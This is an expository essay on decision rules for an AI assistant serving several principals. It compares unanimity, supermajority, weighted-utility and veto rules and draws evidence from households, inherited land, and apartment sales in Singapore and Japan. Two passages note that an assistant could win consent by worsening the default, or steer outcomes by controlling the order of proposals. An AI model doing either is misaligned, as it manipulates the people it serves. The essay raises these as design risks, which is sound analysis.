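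This reply works better for an economist than for an assistant. An economist can ask which changes people would accept from their present position without endorsing that position. An assistant that follows the inertia rule keeps enforcing it, and its designer could have chosen a different default.

### What counts as the default

If the study were already in place, the inertia rule would keep it over Pia's objection. The rule would likewise keep the workshop or the lodger if either were already in place. The housemates' preferences are the same in each case, so the default alone determines the result.

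The table shows how other defaults would affect the choice. The ratings are in the usual order: Nora, Omar, Pia and Quinn.

| What happens if the assistant changes nothing | Ratings | Options everyone prefers |
|---|---|---|
| The boxes stay | 5, 5, 5, 5 | none |
| Damp ruins the boxes | 3, 3, 3, 3 | study, workshop |
| The landlord takes back the room | 2, 2, 2, 2 | study, workshop, lodger |
| The boxes spill over outside Pia's door | 5, 5, 3, 5 | study |
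| The boxes spill over outside Quinn's door | 5, 5, 5, 2 | workshop, lodger |
| Pia gets the room to herself | 3, 3, 9, 3 | none |

A worse default doesn't always make agreement easier. If the default were to give Pia the room, total utility would be lower than if the boxes stayed, but she would veto every alternative. Making the boxes a nuisance for one person removes only that person's veto.

When conditions drift, the default could mean either a state of affairs or a lack of action. Suppose damp lowers everyone's rating of the boxes by one point a month. An assistant that compares each option with the boxes' rating at the time must wait two months before it can build anything. If it uses their average rating over five months, starting with the current one, the comparison point is 3 and it can build the study or the workshop today. It could also define the default as the room's present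 condition, but it would then have to run a dehumidifier to maintain that condition, and a housemate who objected to the bill could fairly complain that this wasn't inaction.

When a lease or budget expires, someone must decide what follows. Under Wicksell's scheme for parliaments, as Rae interprets it, a government needs unanimous consent to continue spending as well as to increase it, so the default is no spending rather than last year's budget. Rae mentions a congressman, Earl Landgrebe, who claimed to have voted against every nonmilitary appropriation in one Congress. Under the rule that Rae attributes to Wicksell, a single member like him could end all existing programs as well as block new ones, whereas he could only block new ones if last year's budget were the default.

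Rae finds another default in the work of John C. Calhoun, the South Carolina politician who opposed federal tariffs in the 1820s. Rae thinks Calhoun wanted each section of society to be able to undo existing policies as well as block new ones. Supporters of unanimity can therefore disagree completely about what should happen when it isn't reached.

When the default is terrible for everyone, inertia rules out few options and gives little guidance for choosing among the rest. Eliaz, Ray and Razin give the example of a university department whose members disagree about which candidate to hire but all dread losing the post. Any acceptable candidate is then a unanimous improvement, so whoever chooses the proposal has a lot of power. If the landlord is about to take back the spare room, an assistant that proposes only the lodger will get four votes, even though the study has a higher total. *Political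 Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies this combination of a fallback and control over the agenda in public spending.

An assistant can also create the default itself. Suppose it uses the free-choice rule to pick the workshop on its first day and then follows the inertia rule. The workshop stays, although an identical assistant serving identical people might have picked the study and kept that. In his theory of individual choice, Bewley accepts that two people with the same preferences can choose differently and that neither will then want to switch to the other's choice. This is harder to accept in an assistant, because its arbitrary first choice keeps favoring whichever principals happen to like it.

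A designer could prevent this by defining the default as what would have happened without the assistant, but after several years nobody may know what that is. The designer could also make the assistant's policies expire, but would then need another default to apply afterwards. Whatever the solution, the assistant shouldn't be able to gain consent by making the default worse. If it stacked the boxes outside Pia's door, she would agree to the study, and the inertia rule would count the change as a unanimous improvement.

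### The case for leaving things alone

The best argument for inaction is that an assistant gets its authority from the people it serves. If Pia never agreed that the other three could decide for her, their preference for a study doesn't give the assistant permission to take away her quiet. An essay published by Liberty Fund (2015) states the underlying view, that nothing may be done if anyone would veto it. On this view, imposing a loss on Pia is morally different from failing to provide a gain for Nora. Rae's objection still applies, but it is weaker when the assistant has just arrived and had no part in filling the room with boxes, and it grows stronger as the assistant takes over running the house.

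Consent also matters more when people can leave. Rae accepts that unanimity sustains itself in groups, such as marriages and alliances between near-equals, where any member's departure would deprive the others of the benefits of cooperation. Munger and Vanberg add that easy exit reduces the harm that any decision rule can do, including unanimity. A veto can do less harm to housemates who can switch off the assistant or move out than to citizens who need a public agency's help.

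Uncertainty is another reason for caution. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, imagine two politicians, Ann and Bob, considering a reform. In one possible future, Ann gains 30 units of utility from the reform and Bob loses 70. In the other, Ann loses 70 and Bob gains 30. Both think the probability of the first future could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. At 80%, Ann expects a gain of 10, and at 20%, Bob does. So neither can rank the status quo above the reform, and the free-choice rule permits the reform. But if their utilities count equally, the reform causes a combined loss of 40 in either future. The inertia rule blocks it. This argument does rely on comparing Ann's utility with Bob's, which many supporters of unanimity are unwilling to do.

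A default may also reflect knowledge that the assistant lacks. Gilboa and Wang (2017), in *On Deciding When to Decide*, describe an employee who doesn't know how much to pay into a pension. If the people who designed the form made the most common choice the default, accepting it may be wise. They warn that this kind of imitation can lead a whole group to a poor decision. The argument doesn't support a default that nobody chose for a reason, such as leaving boxes where the movers dropped them.

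The last argument for inaction is that waiting keeps options open. Suppose the study can't be undone, and the assistant thinks there is a one in four chance that Pia would lose 15 points a month instead of one. The others gain nine points a month between them. If we add up the ratings for illustration, building now gains the group an average of 4.5 points a month, or 54 over a year. If a month's wait would reveal Pia's true loss, the assistant could build only when the loss is small. The group would then gain 8 points a month for eleven months in three cases out of four, an average of 66 over the year.

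If the study is easy to undo, acting now is better on the same numbers. The assistant could build it, learn Pia's true loss during the first month and remove the study if the loss is large, for an average gain of 70.5 points. Waiting is also a poor choice when its effects are irreversible, such as when the builder's offer ends on Friday or damp will ruin the room by spring.

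## What is gained and lost by requiring less than unanimity

A group that cannot find a unanimous improvement can still decide if it removes each member's veto. Some laws on jointly owned land, bonds and oil fields do this, as do some councils of governments. It then matters whether the new rule keeps producing decisions as the group grows and how much worse off it can leave a member, since protecting members from loss was a main reason for requiring unanimity.

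### Supermajorities

Requiring eight of ten independent principals to agree, rather than all ten, raises the chance that two options are comparable from 0.2% to 11%. Ten people can divide over two options in 1,024 equally likely ways, and in 112 of them at least eight are on the same side.

This improvement shrinks as the group grows. In the table, two options count as comparable when at least the required share of principals ranks them the same way.

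| Share required | 10 principals | 20 principals | 100 principals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 50% | 6% |
| Two-thirds | 34% | 12% | 0.09% |
| 80% | 11% | 1.2% | one in 900 million |
| All | 0.2% | 0.0002% | practically 0 |

To find one alternative that 80 of 100 principals prefer to a median default, an assistant would have to search about 1.8 billion random alternatives. For a required share q and n principals, the chance that an alternative gets enough support falls roughly as e^(−Dn), where

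D = ln 2 + q ln q + (1−q) ln(1−q).

D equals ln 2 for unanimity, which gives 2^(−n), and is zero only when q is one half. If preferences are independent, the chance of reaching any fixed share above half therefore falls toward zero as principals are added. Requiring less than unanimity only slows the decline, so that at 80% each new principal multiplies the chance by about 0.82 instead of 0.5.

Shared preferences raise the chance of a supermajority far more than the chance of unanimity. With a correlation of 1/2 between principals' preferences, the chance that at least 80% agree about a pair of options is 55% for ten principals and 42% for a hundred, and it never drops below 40%. With a correlation of only 0.2, it levels off at about 9% as the number of principals grows. The chance of unanimity goes to zero in both cases.

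A small change in the threshold can greatly change a proposal's chance of passing or barely affect it, depending on where the threshold is. Dougherty et al. find that proposals are almost certain to pass under a range of low thresholds and almost certain to fail under a range of high ones, with a steep drop in between. If each of 100 people independently has a 70% chance of liking a proposal, it passes 99% of the time when it needs 60 votes and 2% of the time when it needs 80.

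A supermajority rule limits how many people can lose but not how much each can lose. For the four housemates, a three-quarters threshold makes every pair of options comparable except the study and the workshop. Pia would lose one point with the study. If she worked nights and rated it at zero, she would lose five points and it would still pass. *Simple Majority Voting*, another chapter of Buchanan and Tullock's book, makes this objection to majority rule, which counts a passionate opponent and a lukewarm supporter equally. People with allergies or religious prohibitions can no longer block a town's decisions, but they can lose something that no payment would replace.

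### Going in circles

Simple majority rule can compare any two options unless they tie, however large the group. But these comparisons may not form a ranking, because one majority can prefer B to A, another C to B, and a third A to C. Supermajority rules have the same problem. Crès and Tvede (2025), in *Existence of majority equilibria with non-ordered preferences*, give the example of self-interested people dividing a cake. Whatever the division, all but one of them would prefer to take the remaining person's slice and share it among themselves.

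Such votes can leave everyone worse off. Suppose the housemates each pay £300 in rent, and the assistant adopts any change that three of the four prefer. Somebody proposes these changes in turn, each with a fee that raises the total they pay.

| | Nora | Omar | Pia | Quinn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | £300 | £300 | £300 | £300 | £1,200 |
| After vote 1 | £290 | £290 | £290 | £400 | £1,270 |
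| After vote 2 | £280 | £280 | £400 | £390 | £1,350 |
| After vote 3 | £270 | £400 | £390 | £380 | £1,440 |
| After vote 4 | £400 | £390 | £380 | £370 | £1,540 |

In each vote, three of the four people save £10, but after four votes everyone pays at least £70 more than at the start. Petersen's remedy for money pumps would block the fourth change, which leaves everyone worse off than the original arrangement, but allow the first three.

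*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) proves that this danger is widespread under majority rule. When options have several adjustable features, a chain of majority votes can generally lead from almost any option to almost any other, including dominated ones. An assistant that chooses the order of proposals could therefore lead its principals to almost any outcome, with each proposal winning a majority.

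A high enough voting threshold guarantees that at least one option is unbeaten, meaning no other has enough support to replace it. *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives* (Greenberg, 1979) shows that if a proposal has d adjustable features, the required share of votes must exceed d/(d+1). That is one half for one feature, two-thirds for two and 91% for ten. The theorem assumes that preferences have no sudden jumps and that anyone who likes two options also accepts mixtures of them. For a list of m separate options, the share must exceed (m−1)/m, so four housemates choosing among four options need unanimity for the guarantee.

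Crès and Ünver (2005), in *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models*, explain the worst case behind the bound. Suppose three people share a room and disagree about its temperature and the volume of the music. If we plot their ideal settings as the corners of a triangle, we can move any setting inside it toward one of the sides, closer to two people's ideals. Two votes out of three can therefore overturn every setting. If all three must agree, a default inside the triangle stays wherever it happens to be.

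Adding adjustable features therefore makes it easier to find a package that everyone likes under unanimity, but under a weaker rule it raises the number of principals who must approve a change to prevent endless changes. With nine or more adjustable features, ten principals would need unanimity to be sure of having an option that no other can beat.

### The 64% rule

Greenberg's bound covers every possible pattern of preferences. In *On 64%-Majority Rule*, Caplin and Nalebuff (1988) show that a 64% threshold eliminates cycles if voters' attitudes are similar enough. They restrict both the form of individual preferences and the way preferences vary across the population.

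A simple case shows where the 64% threshold comes from. Suppose each person prefers whichever option is closer to their ideal, the ideals are spread evenly over a region with no dents or gaps, and the default is the average ideal. Any proposal divides the region with a flat boundary, and its supporters are on the side that doesn't contain the average. That side can hold at most 1 − (d/(d+1))^d of the people, where d is the number of adjustable features. This limit is 50% for one feature and 56% for two, and it approaches 63.2% as features are added. No proposal can therefore reach 64% support against the default, however many features there are.

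The result doesn't apply to the three people in the triangle because none of them is near the average. A household is usually too small for a smooth spread of preferences, and a town can split into groups with very different preferences. Where the conditions hold, the threshold doesn't have to rise as the group grows, but up to 36% of the group can lose from a change, with no limit on how much they lose.

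Crès and Ünver add that real disputes often have fewer independent dimensions than issues. They cite research on the US Congress in which two dimensions explained most of the variation in votes. They also prove that if a few random ideological dimensions link the issues, and there are enough issues, Greenberg's worst case almost always gains an option that is unbeaten under simple majority rule.

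### Undecided voters

Incomplete preferences make unanimity harder to reach, but they can make majority rule more stable. Crès and Tvede picture the changes a voter prefers to the default as lying inside a cone. If the angle from the cone's center to its edge is 90 degrees, the voter may have an ordinary complete ranking. A voter with a narrower cone supports fewer changes. Crès and Tvede prove that if the angle is below 45 degrees for every voter, some option is unbeaten under simple majority rule, however many features the options have. With two features, an angle below 60 degrees is enough.

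The proof relies on the fact that any two majorities share a member. That person likes both majorities' proposals, so the directions of the two changes can't be far apart. If every change with majority support points in roughly the same direction, the proposals can't surround the default, and a fixed-point theorem then shows that an unbeaten option exists.

Suppose each principal has two value dimensions that favor changes at right angles to each other, and accepts only changes that improve both. With two adjustable features, the changes a principal accepts form a quarter of the plane, so the angle from the center line of that region to either edge is 45 degrees. A thousand such principals would have an option that no other option beats under majority rule, even though unanimity would require a change to improve all 2,000 of their value dimensions.

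Some of this stability is close to paralysis, because Crès and Tvede count a voter who can't compare two options as a vote for the status quo. They also show that, under further assumptions, an unbeaten option remains unbeaten when only voters with a definite preference take part. That makes the result more useful to a designer, but it doesn't show that the unbeaten option is good for the people who voted against it.

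### Adding up utilities

An assistant can always rank its options if it maximizes a weighted sum of its principals' utilities. The classic argument for doing so comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Mongin (1994) states the theorem compactly. Suppose that everyone's preferences over lotteries satisfy standard utility theory, and so do the planner's. If the planner is indifferent whenever all the individuals are, the planner's utility W must have the form

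W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + a_n u_n + b,

where u₁ to u_n are the individuals' utilities and the other letters are constants. The indifference condition means that W depends only on the list of individual utilities. Mixing two lotteries averages everyone's expected utility in the same proportions, the planner's included, and only a weighted sum plus a constant behaves this way.

Harsanyi's theorem assumes, rather than proves, that a planner can compare all options, because the assumption is part of standard utility theory. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, drop that assumption and get a set of weighted sums instead of a single one. Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't supply the weights, which depend on comparisons between people. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* discusses what the philosopher John Broome calls the standard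 objection, that the utility numbers may not measure well-being.

A weighted sum can decide for a group of any size, but it protects each member less as the group grows. With equal weights, a group of ten can impose a nine-point loss on one member if the other nine gain slightly more than a point each. In a group of a hundred, the others need to gain only about a tenth of a point each.

Losses are also common. Suppose the assistant picks the highest total among 100 random alternatives, and each person's gain or loss from each one is drawn independently from a bell curve centered on zero. About 20% of people lose in a group of ten, 40% in a group of a hundred and 47% in a group of a thousand. In the group of a hundred, the losers lose an average of 0.7 standard deviations, while the average gain across the group is only 0.25. After 25 such decisions, about 10% of that group are still worse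 off overall, and after a hundred decisions fewer than 1% are. But a night worker whose housemates have noisy hobbies would keep losing, because her gains and losses wouldn't be independent from one decision to the next.

### Principals with different beliefs

Even a fixed weighted sum can fall short when principals disagree about facts. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets 30 units of utility from the whole cake, 20 from half and none from no cake. Neither cares about the cake's color, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

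Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this bet in advance, and no fixed weights can reproduce it.

Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal only if the assistant evaluates each person's utility using that person's own beliefs and multiplies each person's weight by the probability they gave to what the assistant later observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and Alice thought a red cake was nine times as likely as Bob did, her weight becomes nine times his when the cake is red. When principals have the same beliefs, their relative weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's rule.

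Small differences in belief can add up. If ten observations in a row are each 1.5 times as likely on Nora's beliefs as on Omar's, the ratio of Nora's weight to Omar's grows by a factor of about 58. The same theorem holds for more than two people, so a large group's assistant may end up serving mainly the group's best forecaster. The policy protects each person only in expectation, according to the beliefs they held when they agreed to it. Bob agreed to the bet and ends up with no cake, and he may then no longer want to cooperate. The inertia rule, with a split as the default, would also have allowed the bet, since both people preferred it at the time.

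### A range of weights

Rough comparisons of utility between people can be useful. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, studied cases between full comparability and none. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, recalls Sen's example that we can judge whether Nero gained more from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost without a precise scale of happiness.

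Sen's method allows a range of weights and ranks one option above another only if the first has the higher weighted total under every permitted set of weights. Suppose a point for any housemate can count up to R times as much as a point for any other. A change fares worst when its losers get R times the weight of its gainers, so it counts as an improvement if the total gains are more than R times the total losses.

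| Comparison | Total gains | Total losses | Holds while R is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study over boxes | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Workshop over boxes | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Study over lodger | 7 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Lodger over boxes | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Workshop over lodger | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Study over workshop | 7 | 4 | 1.75 |

If R is 1.5, all six pairs are comparable and the study is best. If R is 3, three pairs are comparable, which is enough to rule out the boxes and the lodger. The assistant can then leave the default under the inertia rule, but it has no basis for choosing between the study and the workshop. As R grows without limit, the rule becomes unanimity again.

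Unlike a supermajority requirement, this rule limits how much anyone can lose. With R at 3, Pia can lose at most a third of the others' combined gains. In a large group, that can still be a large loss, because many small gains add up.

A fixed range also settles few comparisons when there are many principals with independent preferences. With normally distributed gains and R = 2, a random alternative beats a median default about 21% of the time for ten principals but 0.4% of the time for a hundred, because total gains and total losses become nearly equal as the number of principals grows. If the principals' gains have a correlation of 1/2, the chance levels off at about 39%.

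### Giving each principal some decisions

A group can also avoid the problem by asking fewer people about each decision. If only two principals have a say, they rank two options the same way half the time. That chance stays the same as the group grows, provided each decision still concerns only a few people. In the house, each person could decide about their own bedroom, and only Nora and Omar about the wall between theirs. Developers of deployed assistants often rank principals by authority instead, which settles disputes but leaves the lowest-ranked principal unprotected.

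People without a say in a decision can lose whenever it affects them, and when each person decides some matters alone, everyone can lose at once. Suppose Nora is allowed to play the violin in her room, and when she does, she gains one point of utility and Omar loses two. Omar is allowed to fry fish late at night, and when he does, he gains one point and Nora loses two. If both do these things, each ends up a point worse off than if neither did. This is an example of Sen's "impossibility of a Paretian liberal", which *Solomonic judgment vs sophists economists and calculators* describes as a conflict between unanimous preferences and letting individuals decide personal matters.

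The damage can grow with the size of the group. If each person has a habit that gives them one point and costs every other person 0.2, four housemates each end up 0.4 points ahead, but ten each end up 0.8 points behind. All ten would prefer a pact in which everyone gives up their habit, so an assistant could treat the division of authority as the default and still propose changes that everyone prefers to it.

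### Majority rule with a veto

Some people vote no because a change would hurt them, and others because they doubt it would work. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, separate the two by letting voters consent, dissent or veto. A change passes if enough people consent and nobody vetoes it. A dissent counts against the change but can't block it alone.

In their example, three people consider a reform that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each receives a private clue that is right two times out of three. Some people may oppose the reform whatever its merits, and they block it under either rule. The rest want it only if it is good, so they should adopt it when at least two clues are favorable. When there are no firm opponents, unanimity leads to the right decision about 88% of the time. Someone with an unfavorable clue hesitates to block the reform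 because their vote matters only if the other two consent, and that consent suggests the other clues were favorable. With the three-way ballot, they can dissent instead, and the group always makes the best decision its clues allow.

Bouton and colleagues prove that, in this setting, nobody does worse under the new rule than under unanimity, even after learning their own preferences and clue. The proof assumes that voters use the extra choice as intended, but in another equilibrium they behave just as they would under unanimity. The advantage can disappear if voters can share their clues honestly before voting, which an assistant might help them do.

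This rule protects people who know that a change would hurt them, as unanimity does, so it can't prevent paralysis when firm opponents are common. Bouton and colleagues suggest a variant that tolerates a fixed number of vetoes, though they only conjecture that it would work as well. If each of a hundred people has a 1% chance of being a firm opponent, tolerating one veto would raise the chance that a change isn't blocked from 37% to 74%, but the change could then pass despite the veto of one person it would certainly hurt.

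## Evidence from households and jointly owned homes and land

Couples, heirs and apartment owners often need one another's agreement before they can change anything. Couples should find it easiest to agree, because there are only two of them, they share many interests and they can trade favors every day. Land or a building can have hundreds of co-owners, who may have nothing in common except the property.

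### Whether couples use every gain

Economists long modeled a household as a single person with one utility function. Pollak (2005), in *Bargaining Power in Marriage*, describes the evidence that undermined this model. A couple's spending depends on both the amount of their unearned income and which spouse controls it.

Pierre-André Chiappori's *collective model*, introduced in 1988, makes a weaker assumption. The spouses may want different things and bargain in any way they like, but they always reach an undominated outcome. If the model is right, couples never pass up a change that both spouses would prefer.

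Economists can test the model with spending data. Suppose an extra £100 for the wife raises the couple's spending on food by twice as much as an extra £100 for the husband. If the couple is efficient, her £100 should also have twice the effect of his on clothes, travel and everything else. If the household behaved like a single person, the two effects would be equal for every good. Martin Browning, Chiappori and two colleagues ran these tests on Canadian data in 1994. They rejected the single-person model but could not reject efficiency. Most other studies of household spending, in countries including France, Mexico and the United States, have also failed to reject it. The tests can miss waste that is small or that doesn't affect spending, so these results don't prove that couples waste nothing.

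If two people have independent preferences over ten options and the default is chosen at random, there is a 71% chance that at least one other option is better for both of them. Couples can also give way on one decision in return for getting their way on another, so independent preferences alone should not paralyze them. Households that seem to have improvements available and don't make them are a more serious challenge to the collective model.

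### Farm plots in Burkina Faso

In much of rural Burkina Faso, members of the same household farm separate plots. *Gender, Agricultural Production and the Theory of the Household* (Udry, 1995) uses this custom to look for waste. The data cover 150 households in six villages and 4,655 plots over three growing seasons. Udry compared plots that men and women in the same household had planted with the same crop in the same year, allowing for differences such as plot size.

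Yields on the women's plots were about 30% lower, because the households put more labor and fertilizer on the men's. Each extra bag of fertilizer adds less to a harvest than the one before, so moving some from his plot to hers would have raised the household's total output, and the spouses could have shared the gain. Udry estimated that households lost about 6% of their output by dividing labor and fertilizer this way, although the farmers' average income was under $100 a year.

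Kazianga and Wahhaj (2016), in *Intra-household Resource Allocation and Familial Ties*, found that the waste depends on who lives together. In nuclear families, which they define as a man, his wife or wives and their children, yields on individual plots came close to those on the family's collective land. The gap was much larger in extended households, which include other relatives or unrelated people. Nuclear families, unlike extended households, also shared the effects of a bad harvest efficiently. Extended households are larger on average, but the pattern persisted among households of similar size. Kazianga and Wahhaj attribute it to closer relatives caring more about one another, which fits the view that shared interests matter more than headcount. But families chose whom to live with, so the two kinds of household may differ in ways the data don't record.

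Rangel and Thomas (2020), in *Decision-Making in Complex Households*, dispute the whole approach. They repeated Udry's test on a 2014 survey and again found lower yields on women's plots. But individual farmers also failed the test across their own plots, where disagreement with a spouse could not be the cause. They think it more likely that farmers know things about their soil that the survey missed. When they examined the same households' spending, they could not reject efficiency, even in households with several wives, as long as they allowed for up to three decision makers. Another team had rejected efficiency using spending data from about 500 households in one northern province, but it had no data on prices.

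Their criticism makes the 6% estimate doubtful, but it doesn't settle whether households are efficient. In *Intra-household Experiments*, a survey of laboratory experiments with couples and families, Munro (2015) reports little evidence of efficient decisions. Unobserved soil quality can't explain this result, because researchers set the payoffs in these experiments.

Even if Udry was right, these households were not paralyzed. They planted, harvested and ate together. An improvement that everyone could have accepted was available, but they had no way to carry it out, and neither a longer list of options nor a weaker voting rule would have given them one.

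### What couples fall back on

Early bargaining models assumed that spouses who failed to agree would divorce. That is hard to believe for most disagreements, such as Pollak's examples of what to watch on television and what to have for dinner. Lundberg and Pollak (1993), in *Separate Spheres Bargaining and the Marriage Market*, proposed a different fallback, in which the spouses stay married but stop cooperating, and each does only the tasks that custom assigns to husbands or wives. In this kind of marriage, which the economist Theodore Bergstrom called "harsh words and burnt toast," one spouse might look after the children and the other the house, with neither considering how much more the other would like done.

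In this model, failed bargaining leads to an entrenched default, in which both spouses may work hard. The default also affects the agreements that couples do reach. Suppose a government pays a child allowance to mothers instead of fathers, and a mother would receive it after a divorce in either case. If the default is divorce, the change does not affect how a married couple divides its money. If the default is an uncooperative marriage, the change can give the wife a larger share, because she would have more to live on if cooperation ended. A household assistant's default could similarly favor one spouse in every negotiation, even if the couple never uses it.

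The law also affects which fallback applies. Lundberg and Pollak's chapter *Separate-Spheres Bargaining and the Marriage Market*, a later version of the paper, compares two divorce rules. Under the first, either spouse can obtain a divorce alone, so a couple that cannot agree stays together only if both prefer to. Under the second, divorce requires both spouses' consent, so the couple stays together unless both prefer to separate.

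Couples can also miss gains because they can't bind themselves to promises. In *Efficiency in Marriage*, Lundberg and Pollak (2003) study how two-career couples decide where to live. Suppose a move would raise a couple's joint income by £600 a month, but the wife's new job would also strengthen her bargaining position, leaving her £700 better off and her husband £100 worse off. She could promise him £200 a month, which would leave both ahead. But she could break the promise after the move, so he refuses to go. The prospect of future cooperation may be enough to make spouses keep everyday promises, but it is less effective when a decision permanently shifts bargaining power. An assistant that manages the couple's money could make the payments automatically, if neither spouse could cancel them alone.

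### Inherited land in the United States

Unlike the number of spouses in a marriage, the number of people who own a piece of land can grow over time. When an American landowner dies without a will, state law by default makes the heirs *tenants in common*, so each owns a share of the whole property instead of a separate piece. Land inherited this way is called *heirs' property*. According to the Uniform Law Commission's *The Uniform Partition of Heirs Property Act* (2026), the resulting problems mainly affect middle- and low-income families and have been especially severe for rural African American families.

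Any co-owner can usually use the land, but selling or mortgaging all of it requires everyone's agreement. The Southern Rural Development Center's *A Guide to Addressing Heirs Property* (2023) says that decisions about such land often need the consent of all the co-owners. But any co-owner can ask a court to end the shared ownership. The court may divide the land or order its sale, and the National Agricultural Law Center's *Heirs Property Factsheet* (2021) says that sale is more common. The family often loses the land as a result.

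Suppose every owner leaves three children, no one makes a will, and each generation has died before the next inherits. The table assumes that the heirs decide independently and that each has an even chance of liking a given change and a 2% chance of asking for a sale in any year.

| Owners | Number | All want a given change | No one asks for a sale in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 3 | 1 in 8 | 55% |
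| Grandchildren | 9 | 1 in 512 | 16% |
| Great-grandchildren | 27 | 1 in 134 million | 0.4% |

As the family grows, it becomes less able to agree on how to use the land and more likely to lose it. Any heir can force a sale, just as either spouse can divorce without the other's consent, so the heirs can keep the land only as long as they all agree to.

Real families hold on to land more often than this table suggests. LiKEN's *Examining the Efficacy of the Uniform Partition of Heirs' Property Act* identified 62,806 parcels of heirs' property in Alabama, Georgia and Kentucky alone, so many heirs must either want to keep the land or not know that they can force a sale. The parcels cover about 889,000 acres, and the land is assessed at $1.3 billion, an average of 14 acres and $21,000 per parcel. The legal cost of finding every heir and getting their signatures could therefore use up much of what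 a family would gain from an agreement.

The effects of inaction are harder to measure. *Solutions For Heirs Property Owners* (2023) concludes that many acres of farmland lie idle because of heirs' property and because too few state laws help families clear their titles. The Southern Rural Development Center cites a study that found Philadelphia spent more than $20 million maintaining abandoned property and lost about $5 million a year in taxes. But property can stand empty for many reasons, and those figures don't isolate disagreement among heirs.

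When one co-owner seeks a forced sale, the Uniform Partition of Heirs Property Act, which 19 states had adopted by 2021, gives the others a right to notice, an appraisal and first refusal. If they don't buy, the court supervises a sale at fair market value. At the average assessed value in LiKEN's study, a share of one twenty-seventh would cost less than $800, so relatives who want to keep the land may be able to buy out one who doesn't.

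This makes leaving less destructive, but it doesn't help the remaining owners agree on what to do with the land. A buyout removes one owner, and going from 27 owners to 26 only doubles the chance of unanimity in the table, to one in 67 million.

### Selling an apartment building in Singapore

In Singapore, the owners of an apartment development can sell the whole site to a developer in a *collective sale*. Before 1999, a single owner could block the sale, according to Stacked Homes' *How condo en bloc sales became a speculative exit strategy in Singapore*. Parliament then replaced unanimity with a supermajority rule because, according to *En Bloc Sales in Singapore*, unanimous consent had been difficult to get. The new rule required 90% consent in developments less than ten years old and 80% in older ones.

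On September 8, 2026, Singapore's Parliament again lowered the level of owner consent required for a collective sale, to 70% for developments aged 40 to 59 years and 65% for those aged 60 or more. The Parliament of Singapore's *Land Titles (Strata) (Amendment) Bill* (2026) lets the minister set the starting date. The Straits Times' *Lower en bloc thresholds address costs of maintaining old properties, facilitate renewal* reports that about 20,000 homes in nearly 250 developments are at least 40 years old. That averages about 80 homes per development.

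The table gives the chance that 80 owners with equal shares would approve a proposal if each had an even chance of liking it. The last column assumes a correlation of 1/2 between their preferences, as in the bell-curve model.

| Consent required | Owners needed | Independent owners | Correlation of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 | one in 10²⁴ | 1% |
| 90% | 72 | one in 37 trillion | 11% |
| 80% | 64 | one in 34 million | 21% |
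| 70% | 56 | one in 4,400 | 31% |
| 65% | 52 | one in 210 | 36% |

Large developments do reach these thresholds, so their owners are not deciding independently. The Business Times' *En bloc sale framework recalibrated* reports that several large developments collected 70% of signatures within six months. A high offer from a developer appeals to most owners at once, and dividing the proceeds compensates them in cash. If such an offer gave each of 80 owners an independent 70% chance of agreeing, lowering the required share of owners from 80% to 70% would raise the chance of a sale from about 3% to 55%.

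A lower threshold won't help where most owners don't want to sell. *En bloc reforms welcomed, but concerns raised over timeline* (Leong, 2026) describes outdated wiring and lifts, water seepage and rising maintenance costs at Laguna Park. Yet its fifth attempt at a collective sale won less than 50% support. The decay makes staying worse for everyone, which should make a sale more attractive, but the owners may still expect to lose more by moving. Their decision may be reasonable, unlike one owner blocking 79 others.

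Singapore's law minister, Edwin Tong, described a different problem, in which owners can neither maintain a building properly nor agree to replace it. Modernizing one lift costs at least S$120,000, and replacing it costs S$200,000 to S$300,000. Owners who expect a sale have little reason to pay for either, so repeated failed attempts to sell could speed up the building's decay.

The amendments also make unwelcome sale attempts harder to start and quicker to end. CNA's *MPs raise concerns over shorter timeline for signature collection* reports that forming a sale committee will require a request from 35% of owners, the period for collecting signatures will fall from twelve months to six, and the waiting period after a failed attempt will rise from two years to three.

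These limits reduce how often owners face pressure to sell, but not what they can lose in a sale. In *Condo en bloc rules are changing, and neighbours will feel it first*, the law professor Gabriel Kor notes that an objection succeeds only if an owner would get back less than they paid or too little to clear their mortgage. An elderly resident can't block a sale because she would lose her neighbors and her doctor. A court can award objectors extra money, but only up to a new limit of 0.5% of a home's sale proceeds or S$2,000, whichever is higher. For a home that sells for S$1.5 million, that is S$7,500. Kor also describes an owner who signed, despite the tax she would owe, after neighbors asked her almost daily, so a signature doesn't always mean that the owner prefers the sale.

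### Rebuilding in Japan

Japanese law has long set different thresholds for each kind of change to a shared building. *Condominium Unit Ownership Act to be revised in 2024* lists the older rules, which required the consent of more than half of the owners for simple repairs, three-quarters for major alterations and four-fifths for rebuilding. Selling the building and its land required every owner's consent until December 2014, when the threshold fell to four-fifths for buildings that predated the 1981 earthquake code.

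By April 2013, owners in Japan had redeveloped only 183 buildings, with 14,000 apartments, according to Japan Property Central's *Revision to condominium redevelopment law could unlock potential development sites* (2014). The country then had 5.9 million apartments, 1.06 million of them in buildings that predated the 1981 code. The redeveloped buildings averaged about 77 apartments, so the figures for 80 owners apply to them fairly well. Independent owners would almost never have reached four-fifths approval, while owners with a correlation of 1/2 would have approved about one proposal in five. We can't tell from the small number of projects which model is closer, because many buildings may never have had a proposal. Rebuilding can also cost owners money and force them to move out for years.

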